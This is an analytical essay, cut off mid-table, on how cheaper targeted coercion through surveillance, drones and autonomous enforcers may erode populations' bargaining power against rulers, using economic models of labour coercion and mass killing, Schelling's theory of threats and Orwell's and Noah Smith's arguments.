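# How cheaper discriminate coercion changes the strategic value of populations to rulers

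## What rulers gain from a population, and what discriminate coercion is

Discriminate coercion is force, or the threat of force, that a ruler aims at chosen individuals for what they did or may do, while sparing those who comply. For example, a ruler might arrest the organisers of a strike and leave the other strikers alone, rather than shell the district where the strikers live. Rulers have long practised discriminate coercion, but it has required many people: informers to name the organisers, police to arrest them, and jailers willing to hold them. Cheap cameras, phone records, drones and software may reduce the number of people needed. One argument is that, if they do, subjects will lose much of what they could once demand from their rulers, and that this change will be deeper than any caused by weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons).

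People easily confuse the strategic value of a population with its bargaining power. Strategic value is what a ruler gains by having the population alive and under control, minus the resources spent on controlling it. Bargaining power is what subjects can obtain from a ruler because the ruler would lose something if they refused, left or revolted. The two can differ greatly. Slaves on Caribbean sugar islands, for example, made their owners rich but could demand almost nothing.

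### What a ruler gets, and who keeps it

People produce food, cloth, machines and services, and pay taxes out of this output. Some fight other states as soldiers. Some serve as enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police and informers a ruler uses to coerce everyone else. Others run the administration that counts the harvest, collects the tax and pays the troops.

A ruler short of one of these can sometimes use another instead. Evsey Domar (1969) describes a Russian case in *The Causes of Slavery*, drawing on the historian Kliuchevsky. From the later fifteenth century Russia fought long wars on its western and southern borders, and taxes could not pay for the forces it needed. The state therefore gave land to its military servitors, who fed and armed themselves from the labour of the peasants on it. This made the peasants more important than ever to the state's defence, and over the next two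 centuries they became serfs.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) offers a model that explains this outcome. An employer can buy "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. The worker has an outside option worth *ū*, which is what they get by refusing the employer's terms. Guns at level *g* reduce that worth by *g*, so the worker will accept any offer worth at least *ū* − *g*. The employer pays a wage when the work succeeds, and it succeeds with probability *a*, which stands for the worker's effort. One more unit of guns lets the employer cut that wage by one unit, saving *a* on average. The employer therefore gains most from guns where it wants the most effort.

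Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landlord can hire guards for 7 coins a year. Their threat makes running away 10 coins worse for a peasant, so the landlord can offer 10 coins less after a good harvest. While grain is cheap, the landlord asks for moderate work, which brings a good harvest five years in ten. Guards would save an average of only 5 coins a year in pay, so the landlord doesn't hire them. When the price of grain doubles, the landlord wants careful work, which brings a good harvest nine years in ten. Guards would now save 9 coins a year, so the landlord hires them. The peasant has become more valuable to the landlord but is 10 coins a year worse off, even after payment for the extra work. Of those 10 coins, the landlord saves 9 and pays the guards 7. The peasant loses the remaining coin's worth through harsher punishment after bad harvests, which benefits nobody.

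Something like this happened in Russia, where landlords tightened their control over peasants' movement and labour as demand for grain grew, according to an account from the New Economic School in Moscow. But scarce and valuable labour does not always lead to bondage. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, historians have long argued against Domar that serfdom declined after the Black Death, when labour was scarcer than ever, because vacant holdings gave peasants somewhere else to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model allows for both outcomes, because in it a shortage of workers increases coercion only if it raises the price of what they produce by more than it raises the value of their outside options.

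So knowing a population's value to a ruler is not enough to know what the population can keep. That depends largely on what happens to a person who refuses. The model is limited here because its worker can accept or run away, but cannot organise a strike or storm a palace. Subjects of a state have sometimes been able to do both.

### Four costs of discriminate coercion

In *The Logic of Violence* (2006), a study of civil war, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls violence selective when those who use it intend to establish individual guilt, and indiscriminate when they settle for guilt by association, whether with a family, a village or a nation. Discriminate coercion is a broader term, since it includes threats, fines and arrests, and covers peacetime as well as war. Selective violence can be widespread, and by one estimate that Kalyvas cites, the Vietcong selectively assassinated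 as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half. Even a force that kills isolated individuals at random gets the effects of selective violence for as long as people believe it is choosing the guilty.

Kalyvas conjectures that indiscriminate violence usually backfires in civil war, though he notes exceptions. He argues that armies use it anyway mainly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. The resources that selective violence requires are therefore important, and they fall into four parts.

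To coerce discriminately, a ruler has to find out who did what. Kalyvas describes a circle in which information comes from collaborators, who need protection that only a force already in control of the area can provide. Armies without informers have to guess whom to punish. In *Police Drones Are Now Watching You*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks technology has begun to break this circle, because governments can now cheaply collect good intelligence on large numbers of people.

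Next, someone has to reach the person, which even well-armed states have failed to do. Kalyvas describes one German-occupied area of the Soviet Union, 43,000 square miles with more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, where the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties, or about one for each settlement. Only 300 of those men took active measures against the partisans. A Pakistani officer estimated that his army needed 375,640 men to face the insurgency in Bangladesh; it had 41,060. General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, said that a permanent presence in every district would have taken "literally millions of men".

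Once a ruler has identified a person and can reach them, shooting or arresting them has seldom cost much. A weapon that only makes killing cheaper therefore changes little. Drones matter to this argument because they can reach people whom a patrol cannot. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, might also affect the remaining cost.

Rulers still need their enforcers to obey. Police and soldiers want pay and privileges, take bribes, and sometimes refuse to fire on crowds that include their relatives. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, mentions the old remedy of recruiting enforcers from a different ethnic group than the people they police, and suggests that autonomous weapons would offer the same advantage at scale. The scholar Heather Roff has also written on what automated enforcers would mean for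 popular resistance. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, describes China's surveillance state as corrupt, expensive and labor-intensive, and reports that the Communist Party wants to replace it with a system that needs few people, in which AI works through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

Lowering one of these costs does not fully make up for the others. A ruler with a perfect list of dissidents cannot coerce them if no police are willing to act on the list. When one cost collapses, the others still limit what the ruler can do, which is a reason for caution about any forecast based on the price of cameras or drones alone.

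### Why a threat needs an assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling, in his 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, so it can accomplish only what needs no help from the victim. Coercion gets the victim to do something by influencing the victim's choice. Schelling's example is the hold that police use to walk a man to jail. The hold hurts only while he resists, so he chooses to walk.

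For coercion to work, the victim must believe that defiance will bring pain and be assured that compliance will not. Certain death, Schelling wrote, may stun a man but "gives him no choice". In a later chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears a promise not to shoot if he stops. For the same reason, governments that want rebels to surrender have to make an amnesty credible.

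Suppose a ruler threatens to destroy a rebellious city with everyone in it. Whether a baker there lives or dies depends on what thousands of other people do, so her own obedience does little to protect her. If the rebels can hide her, she may be safer with them. Kalyvas quotes a German wartime report that attributes this reasoning to the average citizen of the occupied Soviet Union, for whom staying with the Germans meant being shot by one side or the other sooner or later, while joining the partisans offered a chance of living. In occupied Poland, members of the resistance often had better papers, better cover stories and friends with bribe money, so they were in some ways less exposed than people who had done nothing. A weapon that kills the obedient along with the defiant encourages people to reason this way. Apart from its effect on their choices, it also kills the bakers, taxpayers and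 recruits whom the ruler wanted to keep.

The first limit to this point is that a weapon of mass destruction can come with an assurance that surrender will end the attacks, if its target is a government that can surrender on everyone's behalf. Schelling interpreted the bombing of Hiroshima this way, as an attempt to influence the survivors in Tokyo. A scattered population of discontented subjects has no one who can accept terms for everyone.

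Terror without assurance can also be of some use to a ruler who has no rival. Kalyvas allows that random violence may work for a dictator, because people with nobody to defect to may become passive. Greek psychiatrists who studied Athens under German terror found that the daily expectation of an unknown misfortune paralysed most people. Passivity is enough for a ruler who only wants quiet, but it is a poor basis for a tax system or an army.

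Being able to punish precisely does not guarantee that people will trust a ruler to spare them if they comply. Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls a similar problem between states the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. By one count he cites, stronger states that tried to make another state act got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time. Targets fear that a concession will reveal something new and bring a further demand, or that they will be punished whatever they do. Pauly studies states with nuclear programmes, not citizens, but part of his reasoning applies to both. Theorists used to take assurance for granted because punishment is costly, and a coercer that has already got its way should not want to bear that cost. This reason weakens as punishment gets cheaper, because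 a ruler who can hurt one person at almost no cost can spare those who comply but can also hurt them anyway.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the argument needs six premises.

1. The cost of discriminate coercion is falling, and falling in whichever of its four parts used to set the limit. Market prices, field reports and surveillance records bear on this. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that AI may make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but doubts the promise of predictive control on a large scale, and points to China's cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening.

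2. When the cost falls, rulers use more discriminate coercion, and use it in place of concessions or of indiscriminate violence. Secret police archives and data on digital surveillance can show whether they have done so.

3. Discriminate force secures compliance where indiscriminate force would provoke resistance. The evidence comes from wartime studies, including natural experiments, which use an accident of weather, rules or timing in place of random assignment. It also comes from research on targeted killing, the planned killing by a state of a particular person who is not in its custody.

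4. Machines can replace enforcers who might refuse. Past uprisings show how much such refusals have mattered, and therefore how much a ruler would gain by ending them.

5. Subjects who cannot safely refuse, leave or revolt obtain less from their ruler, even if they are worth as much as before. Formal models can establish whether this follows and under what conditions. Long-run history can indicate whether it has happened.

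6. Weapons of mass destruction changed the bargain less, because they cannot spare the compliant and they destroy what the ruler wants. The logic of threat and assurance supports this, and the record of political rights since 1945 can test it. The international lawyer Richard Falk has likewise compared drones with nuclear weapons.

The other premises can hold even if the fourth is false. A ruler who still depends on human police may control subjects more tightly if those police know whom to arrest. The sixth premise only compares two kinds of weapon, and could be true even if neither had changed much. The claim that machines will replace workers is not among the premises. Such replacement would lower a population's strategic value, but it is a separate claim, even though the same people often make both.

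### From Orwell's rifle to Smith's robots

George Orwell made an early version of this argument in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. He complained that the newspapers had neglected the most urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it is to make. He proposed that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to produce, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets and rifles as democratic ones. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak" until somebody finds a defence against it. He thought an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have brought back barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. Since only three or four countries could afford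 the real bomb, he expected a few super-states that would leave each other alone and use the bomb, or the threat of it, against people unable to retaliate. It might rob "the exploited classes and peoples" of all power to revolt.

That prediction contradicts the sixth premise. Schelling's chapter contains a reply to it, though he was not addressing Orwell. He wrote that nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that an ice pick cannot. By August 1945 the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan without them. On this view, subject peoples are helpless because they have already lost, and the bomb only lets the victor kill them faster. Orwell's rule about who can afford the dominant weapon may still be right, but his application of it to revolts looks weaker because he does not explain how a government would use an atomic bomb on rebels who live among its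 own taxpayers.

The blogger Noah Smith (2014) extended this argument to drones in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*. In the version published by the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, he argued that the gun matters because anybody can quickly learn to use one. Once infantry with guns dominated warfare, military success depended on motivating large numbers of people, and even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. That dependence ends when robot armies become cheaper than infantry, and the resulting tyranny would survive any shift in popular opinion. Smith also distinguished the two quantities introduced at the start of this section. People already worried about a day when the rich no longer need everyone else, he wrote, but a day when the rich no longer fear everyone else would be worse. As a preview, he pointed to Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran,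 which live on resource rents (income from oil, minerals and similar sources that needs few workers). These states already spend heavily on preventing revolt, and he asked what they would do as repression got cheaper.

Smith's article is mostly about the fourth premise. It has little on finding out who did what, and its robots flush gunmen out of buildings rather than pick one organiser out of a crowd. Smith also disagrees with Orwell. By Orwell's rule, cheap drones should help the weak, and The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* concludes roughly that cheap AI drones weaken the state's control of territory and strengthen local groups. The disagreement arises because each rifle needs a person to carry it, which Orwell had no reason to mention. A ruler who wants ten thousand rifles in the field needs ten thousand people to agree. Autonomous drones would remove that requirement,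 so although their low price would favour the weak, not needing soldiers would favour whoever could buy the most drones.

In 2025 Smith wrote in *The future of war is the future of society* that the war in Ukraine had vindicated the prediction, since drones were causing most daily casualties along a front 20 to 25 kilometres deep. The prediction has held up very well for battlefields. However, humans were still piloting the drones, and a war between two armies is weak evidence about the relationship between a ruler and his subjects.

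Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, which makes a similar case, objected more strongly to the political half of the forecast. One asked why democracies had not followed if longbows, pikes and guns had beaten the mounted knight by about 1500. Another argued that persuading people to go along is harder for an occupier than winning battles. This reader said that a modern economy yields almost nothing to a government its people reject, and that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. The other side replied that a ruler who lives off mines and robots no longer needs people to go along. A further commenter said the dispute might depend on the ruler's willingness to kill. Killing people reduces output for a ruler who depends on their work, but not for one who depends only on the mine.

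## Bargaining models: what cheaper precise force does to a population's value and to its share

A ruler who lives off people's work has reasons to keep them alive that a ruler who lives off a mine does not, and economic models can show how much those reasons are worth. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, used earlier to explain why a landlord might hire guards, has one worker who can only accept an offer or run away. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a whole group, which can fight its rulers and be killed by them. In both models, we can make force cheaper or more precise and work out who gains.

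### An employer buys guns

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer first buys guns and offers the worker a contract that sets a wage for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who refuses gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the outside option and *g* is the employer's guns. A worker who accepts then decides how hard to work. Harder work makes success more likely, but each additional unit of effort burdens the worker more than the last. The employer sees only whether the work succeeded. Since the worker owns nothing, the employer can't collect a fine after a failure and has to rely on wages and physical punishment.

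As with the landlord's guards, an extra unit of guns saves the employer *a* on average, where *a* is the probability of success. The employer keeps buying until the next unit would cost more than that:

η χ′(*g*) = *a*

Here χ′(*g*) is the marginal cost of guns when the employer has *g* of them, and η is a general price of coercion that multiplies the total cost. This price depends on technology, but also on law and institutions, such as whether slavery is legal (Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example). A cheaper camera and a weaker labour law can therefore have the same effect.

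When η falls, the employer buys more guns. This lowers the wages paid for each success, so the employer wants more successes and asks for more effort. More successes also mean more chances to save on wages, which makes still more guns worth buying. Guns and effort are therefore complements in this model, meaning that having more of one raises the value of the other.

This example uses invented numbers to show the sizes involved. Suppose a success is worth 5 to the employer and the worker's outside option is worth 1. Effort that brings success with probability *a* gives the worker a disutility of −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, and guns cost η*g*²/2. Solving the model gives the following rounded results.

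| Price of guns (η) | Chance of success | Average output | Employer's profit | Worker's payoff | Total of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guns available | 0.73 | 3.65 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 3.84 | 2.24 | 0.23 | 2.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 2.55 | −0.60 | 1.95 |

From the top row to the bottom row, output rises by about a tenth and profit by 30 percent. The worker loses 1.60, of which the employer gains only 0.59. The rest goes to guns and harsher punishment after failures. So the worker's strategic value to the employer rises, while the worker's payoff falls below zero.

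Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that these effects run in the same direction whatever numbers are used. Cheaper guns raise effort and hurt the worker, and the combined payoff is lower with coercion than without it. If guns get cheap enough, the employer demands so much effort that the harm to the worker from the last unit exceeds the value of what it produces. They use this result to reinterpret the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's well-known finding that slaves in the American South were highly productive. Fogel and Engerman thought slavery might have been economically efficient, but in the model, high productivity is also expected when coercion destroys more value than it creates.

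The result changes if the employer has enough information to dictate effort directly, a case Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider. Each unit of guns then saves a full unit of pay, rather than *a* units, until there is no pay left to cut, so the employer buys more guns. In the illustration, with η at 1, the worker's payoff falls from 0.23 to zero and profit rises from 2.24 to 2.71. The total rises from 2.48 to 2.71, mainly because the employer no longer has to punish anyone for a failed harvest. Surveillance of this kind removes some of the waste in coercion, but about half of the employer's gain comes from the worker.

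Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that under perfect monitoring no punishments would occur, since everybody would do as the contract required. A country with few arrests may therefore have very little coercion or a great deal of it. Incomes can also be a misleading measure of coercion, because an employer who demands a lot of effort pays out wages often. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the International Labour Organization's finding that forced labourers often earn about as much as comparable free workers.

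In this model, a coerced worker gains nothing from being valuable. More productive employers use more guns, so the worker is better off with an unproductive one. Workers who expect this will learn skills that would help them elsewhere and neglect skills that only their present employer can use. They also have a reason to sabotage the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this may be why forced labour has been common in work that needs brute effort and fairly rare in work that needs skill and care. If they are right, a ruler who coerces engineers and nurses the way landlords coerced field hands will get less out of them than the table implies. This supports the reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* who thought a modern economy yields little to a government its people reject, though the model doesn't estimate how big the loss would be.

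### The value of having somewhere else to go

Now suppose the worker's outside option improves from 1 to 1.5 while the price of guns stays at 1. The worker's payoff rises from 0.23 to 0.76, slightly more than the outside option does. Getting hard work from a worker with a better alternative costs more, so the employer settles for less effort. Successes then become rarer, so guns save less money and the employer buys fewer of them.

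Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, found this pattern on 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies between emancipation in 1838 and 1913. Smallholders could avoid the plantations more easily on some islands than on others, and this changed over time for reasons outside their control. Where avoiding the plantations became easier, planters lost power, incarceration rates and formal agricultural employment fell, and agricultural wages rose. Reduced coercion statistically explains most of the rise in wages. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, wages over the period rose 38 percent more in Grenada, where plantation crops had shrunk to about a quarter of exports by 1913, than in Barbados, where plantations still dominated the economy.

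This is good evidence that alternatives limit coercion, but only indirect evidence about cheaper force, because the study tracks how easily people could get away, not what it cost planters to threaten them.

An alternative is also worth less if it lies within reach of somebody else with guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give each runaway a probability γ of ending up with another coercive employer, and otherwise a free wage *ũ*. If all employers use the same level of guns, the worker's payoff works out at

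*ũ* − *g*/(1 − γ)

When other coercers capture half of all runaways, workers lose two units for every unit of guns. For the subjects of a state, the nearest equivalent to running away is emigration. People can leave a country whose government has bought better tools of control, but leaving helps much less once neighbouring governments have bought them too.

The return on coercion also depends on when it has to be bought. A landlord can hire guards after finding a peasant to guard, whereas a government has to build a camera network before it knows whom it will want to watch. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse employers who must buy guns before they know whether they will find a worker. The effective price of guns is then η/*L*, where *L* is the chance of finding a worker, so coercion is more profitable where workers are plentiful. By the same reasoning, tools with a high fixed cost suit rulers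 of large populations, who can spread that cost over more people. Informers and patrols don't offer this saving because their numbers have to grow with the number of people they watch.

In this model, the worker always acts alone. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the state lets employers use force. They note that coercion has often ended because political forces changed the rules, but they leave those forces for others to model.

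### A group that can fight back

In Esteban and colleagues' model the subjects can go to war. A country of *N* people consists of two groups, and the group in power has *Nⱼ* members. Every person produces *b* per period. The country also earns resource rents *R*, so there is a surplus of *bN* + *R* to divide. War does damage *d*. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both sides give to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff today. Peace holds only while

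*R* < (*d* − *bN*)(1 − δ) + δ*bNⱼ*

One can reach this condition by comparing two policies. The rulers can keep the peace by giving the other group as much as it could expect to get from fighting. Or they can take the whole surplus today and kill the group, after which they have to do without its work. A group that fights and wins does the same to the rulers, and from then on keeps its own output and all of the rents. If *Nᵢ* is the size of the group out of power, the average value of victory per period is

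*V* = (1 − δ)(*bN* + *R* − *d*) + δ(*bNᵢ* + *R*)

The part with 1 − δ covers the present, when the winner seizes whatever the war has not destroyed, and the part with δ covers all later periods. If the group's chance of winning is *p*, the rulers must give it *pV* to keep the peace. In return they keep its future output, worth δ*bNᵢ* per period. They therefore do better with peace when *pV* is less than δ*bNᵢ*. Esteban and colleagues set the chance of winning equal to the group's share of the population, *Nᵢ*/*N*. Substituting this for *p* and cancelling *Nᵢ* gives the condition above.

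Resource rents make peace harder to sustain because the winner gets all of them however many people die. War damage makes it easier by reducing the value of victory. Current output adds to the prize, since a victor can seize a harvest already in the barn, but later output favors peace because it depends on the people who would produce it staying alive. For rulers who value the future almost as much as the present, the condition for peace reduces to roughly *R* < *bNⱼ*, meaning that rents must be smaller than what the ruling group produces by its own work. The group's size matters because a small ruling group faces a large rival, which has a good chance of winning and is expensive to buy off.

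Esteban and colleagues therefore predict that mass killings are most likely where resource rents are large, labour is unproductive, groups are polarized and institutions restrict the sharing of rents. They tested these predictions by comparing countries and by comparing ethnic groups, and the results confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds, along with other main factors in the model. The comparison of ethnic groups is a useful check because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides their oil. But neither test was designed to show what happens when a group's chance of winning falls while its size stays the same, because in the model the two always move together.

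### Exploited or disposable: an illustration

Precise force would break that link between numbers and strength. Under the original rule, forty people out of a hundred have a 0.4 chance of winning. But if the rulers can arrest the first five who try to organise a revolt, the other thirty-five may never act together. The illustration below keeps the rest of the model but no longer ties *p* to group size, so the rulers can lower it with better tools. It uses invented numbers. The country has 100 people, 40 of them outside the ruling group, rents are 30, war damage is 20 and δ is 0.9. All incomes are averages per period.

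With output of 1 per head, victory is worth 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 70 = 74. At *p* = 0.4, the group therefore gets 0.4 × 74 = 29.6 and the rulers keep the other 100.4 of the surplus. If they killed the group, they would have 0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 90 = 94, so keeping it alive is worth 6.4 to them. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Output per head (*b*) | Chance of winning (*p*) | Group's income | Rulers' income if the group lives | Rulers' income if they kill it | Rulers' gain from keeping it alive |
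|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 29.6 | 100.4 | 94.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 126.3 | 94.0 | 32.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 35.1 | 42.8 | −7.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 30.0 | −11.2 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 28.6 | 30.0 | −1.4 |

When labour is productive, precise force reduces the group's income by seven-eighths and makes the group five times as valuable to the rulers. The group is exploited, in that the rulers want it alive but leave it little. A population is disposable if the rulers would lose nothing by its death, and cheap control alone does not make it so.

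With *b* at 0.2 and the group's chance of winning at its original level, the rulers do better by killing the group. Its work is worth 7.2 per period to them, but buying it off costs 14.9. The group would presumably accept much less to avoid being killed, but on a lower income it would gain by fighting, and it can't commit not to. If precise force lowers the group's chance of winning to 0.05, the rulers prefer to keep it alive because it is no longer a threat.

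When labour is worth nothing, rulers still do better by killing at *p* = 0.05, though only by 1.4. If subjects have a 0.4 chance of winning, rulers prefer killing once output per head falls below about 0.64. If that chance is 0.05, output has to fall below about 0.04. So cheap control makes subjects poorer, but they become disposable only if the value of their work also collapses. Whether AI could cause such a collapse is a separate question from whether it makes coercion cheaper.

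The example also suggests that cheap drones may not protect the weak, even if they raise the group's chance of winning instead of lowering it. With *b* at 1, the group's income rises until that chance reaches about 0.49, and beyond that the rulers would rather kill the group than pay it. This prediction deserves little weight, because the rulers in the example can strike first without cost or risk, which is hard to believe when the group could win nearly half the time.

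Rulers with precise weapons can also kill a few people and keep the rest, an option the model does not include. With *b* at 1, the rulers lose 0.9 per period in work when one organiser dies. If that death reduced the group's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.05, it would save them 25.9. Massacres could therefore become rarer while killings of chosen individuals increase, and a count of massacres alone would not show the increase.

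### What the models leave out

Forty people who receive 3.7 between them have less than a tenth of a unit each, which may be too little to live on. If *b* counts only what people produce beyond their own needs, this doesn't matter. If it counts everything they produce, the rulers have to leave them enough to eat. Suppose that each person needs 0.3 per period, or 12 for the group. With *b* at 1, keeping the group alive is still worth 24 to the rulers. With *b* at 0.2, it is not worthwhile, because the group's work brings in 7.2 and its upkeep takes 12. People then become disposable once their work brings in less than their keep, which happens when output falls below about a third of a unit per head, well above 0.04. Rulers might also let such people fend for themselves, or drive them out, but the model includes neither option.

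The model also leaves out enforcers. Cutting the group's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.05 gives the rulers an extra 25.9 per period, which is the most they would pay for the police and equipment that achieve it. If the police know that the chance would return to 0.4 without them, they can demand a large part of the 25.9. Much of what the subjects lose would then go to the police rather than the rulers. Replacing the police with machines would let the rulers keep that money, so they have a financial motive to automate even if the police are perfectly loyal.

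Treating the ruling group of 60 as united is a simplification, because its members may not trust one another. Suppose that five of them could turn the same tools on the other 55 and hold all 95 outsiders to a 0.05 chance of winning. These five would share 123.8 per period, or nearly 25 each, compared with about 2 each as ordinary members of the group of 60. Precise force could thus shrink what political scientists call the winning coalition, the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power. Those pushed out would lose far more than people who were already subjects. Many members of a ruling group therefore have a reason to oppose tools that, on the figures in the table, make their group richer.

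Foreign governments can also make killing a population unprofitable. Rulers gain 1.4 per period, less than 5 percent of their rents, by killing a group whose labour is worthless to them and which has little chance of winning. An embargo that cost them 5 percent of their rents would be enough to stop them, if the buyers of their oil or minerals were willing to impose it.

Finally, both models assume that the ruler always targets the right person. Error is central to economic models of Stalin's repression because his police could not tell enemies from everyone else. Errors affect subjects directly and also weaken their reason to obey.

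### Does precision make a ruler's promises believable?

A threat works only if people expect to escape harm by complying, and the models mostly take that expectation for granted. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer is committed to the contract, so the worker has no reason to fear punishment after succeeding. In the illustration with two groups, the group can trust the rulers not to kill it because they need its labour, but nothing would make them keep a promise to pay it more than 3.7. Subjects in that position can believe that they will live and still expect the ruler to take whatever they have left.

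Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain why a stronger coercer has more trouble with such promises. Power makes a threat easier to believe, because a powerful state is more likely to win a fight and so more willing to start one. For the same reason, it can easily make another demand later, so its target has less reason to believe that this demand is the last. Greater power can therefore make a target either more or less willing to give in. A coercer can offset the problem with a reputation for restraint, earned by leaving alone targets that gave in before.

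They tested this in March 2018 by giving 1,028 Americans a hypothetical crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also read that China had either kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or later demanded more from Vietnam. On scales from 0 to 4, Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.45 points and lowered belief in its assurance by about 0.21. Keeping the agreement with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about 0.35 and had no clear effect on belief in the threat. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

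Overall, respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China, because superiority made its threat more believable to a greater degree than it made its assurance less believable. This part of the result may not carry over to rulers and subjects. The typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that when people already believe a threat, more power may add little to it while still damaging the assurance. Subjects of an established police state seem more likely to believe its threats already. They are also deciding about their own lives rather than advising a government in a survey.

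Precision helps with one part of the problem, distinguishing people who defy the ruler from people who comply. Let *q* be the chance that harm reaches somebody who defies, and *e* the chance that it reaches somebody who complies. If the harm is worth *H*, the incentive to comply is (*q* − *e*)*H*. Bombing a whole city makes *q* and *e* equal, so complying gains a person nothing. Suppose that *H* is 100 and a clumsy police force punishes 30 percent of those who defy and 10 percent of those who comply. The incentive to comply is then 20. Better identification might change these rates to 60 percent and 2 percent, which would raise the incentive to 58. But if the ruler, now able to reach anyone cheaply, also makes some new demand and inflicts the same harm over it on another 40 percent of those who complied, the incentive falls to 18, slightly less than under the clumsy police.

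The harm in that last step comes from the ruler's choices, which better aim does not restrain. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* suggests where precision might still help. It finds that targets hold out when one punishment backs many demands, because giving in on one brings no relief. Apartheid South Africa, for example, expected sanctions over its racial policies to continue whatever it did about its nuclear weapons. A government that can attach a separate penalty to each person and each offence could avoid this problem. Targets also hold out when several coercers can punish them independently. Cheaper force probably makes this problem worse, because a local police chief or an employer can then afford tools that only a central government could buy before, and satisfying one coercer gives no protection from the others.

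Surveillance might also reduce a target's fear that a concession will reveal something new and invite further demands. In Pauly's example, Britain and the United States privately showed Muammar Qaddafi's government what they had learned from penetrating the black market that supplied Libya's nuclear programme, so that it could admit to the programme without revealing anything new to them. Police can reassure a suspect in the same way by showing him his own file. Qaddafi accepted the bargain in 2003, but American and British air power helped to overthrow him in 2011.

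## Long-run history: mass armies, weapons of mass destruction and political rights

Neither of these models includes a foreign enemy. A ruler at war needs soldiers as well as workers, and according to a familiar account of modern democracy, rulers granted rights because they needed millions of men to fight. If so, a weapon that lets a ruler win wars with fewer men should weaken the men's leverage over the ruler, and the atomic bomb is an obvious candidate. That would count against the sixth premise of the argument, that weapons of mass destruction changed the bargain less than precise force does.

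### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) gathered figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made armies of millions possible, and that weapons that could deliver explosives precisely from a distance later made them less desirable.

Before railways, supplies were hard to transport, so most armies fed themselves from the land they crossed, and local harvests limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command the larger forces. Radar, lasers and satellites then let states hit targets from a distance, which made gathering large armies in one place less useful and more dangerous. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that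 American precision weapons would defeat their main war plan, a rapid westward advance across Europe by a mass army.

In years of war, the average great-power army had about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Armies' share of the population stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent for the first three centuries, then doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

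In the working-paper version (2012, updated in 2013), Onorato and colleagues used 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war, and compared each country with itself over time. They first checked whether armies changed after 1789, when the French Revolution began; after 1859, when France became the first country to use railways heavily in a war; and after 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective. They then added the length of each country's railway track and whether it had cruise missiles.

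| Change | Soldiers in war years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| After 1789 | No clear change | No clear change |
| After 1859 | +2.0 million | +2.1 points |
| After 1970 | −1.2 million | −2.0 points |
| Each extra 1,000 km of railway | +32,000 to +44,000 | +0.02 to +0.03 points |
| Having cruise missiles | −0.4 to −3.7 million | −1.3 to −3.1 points |

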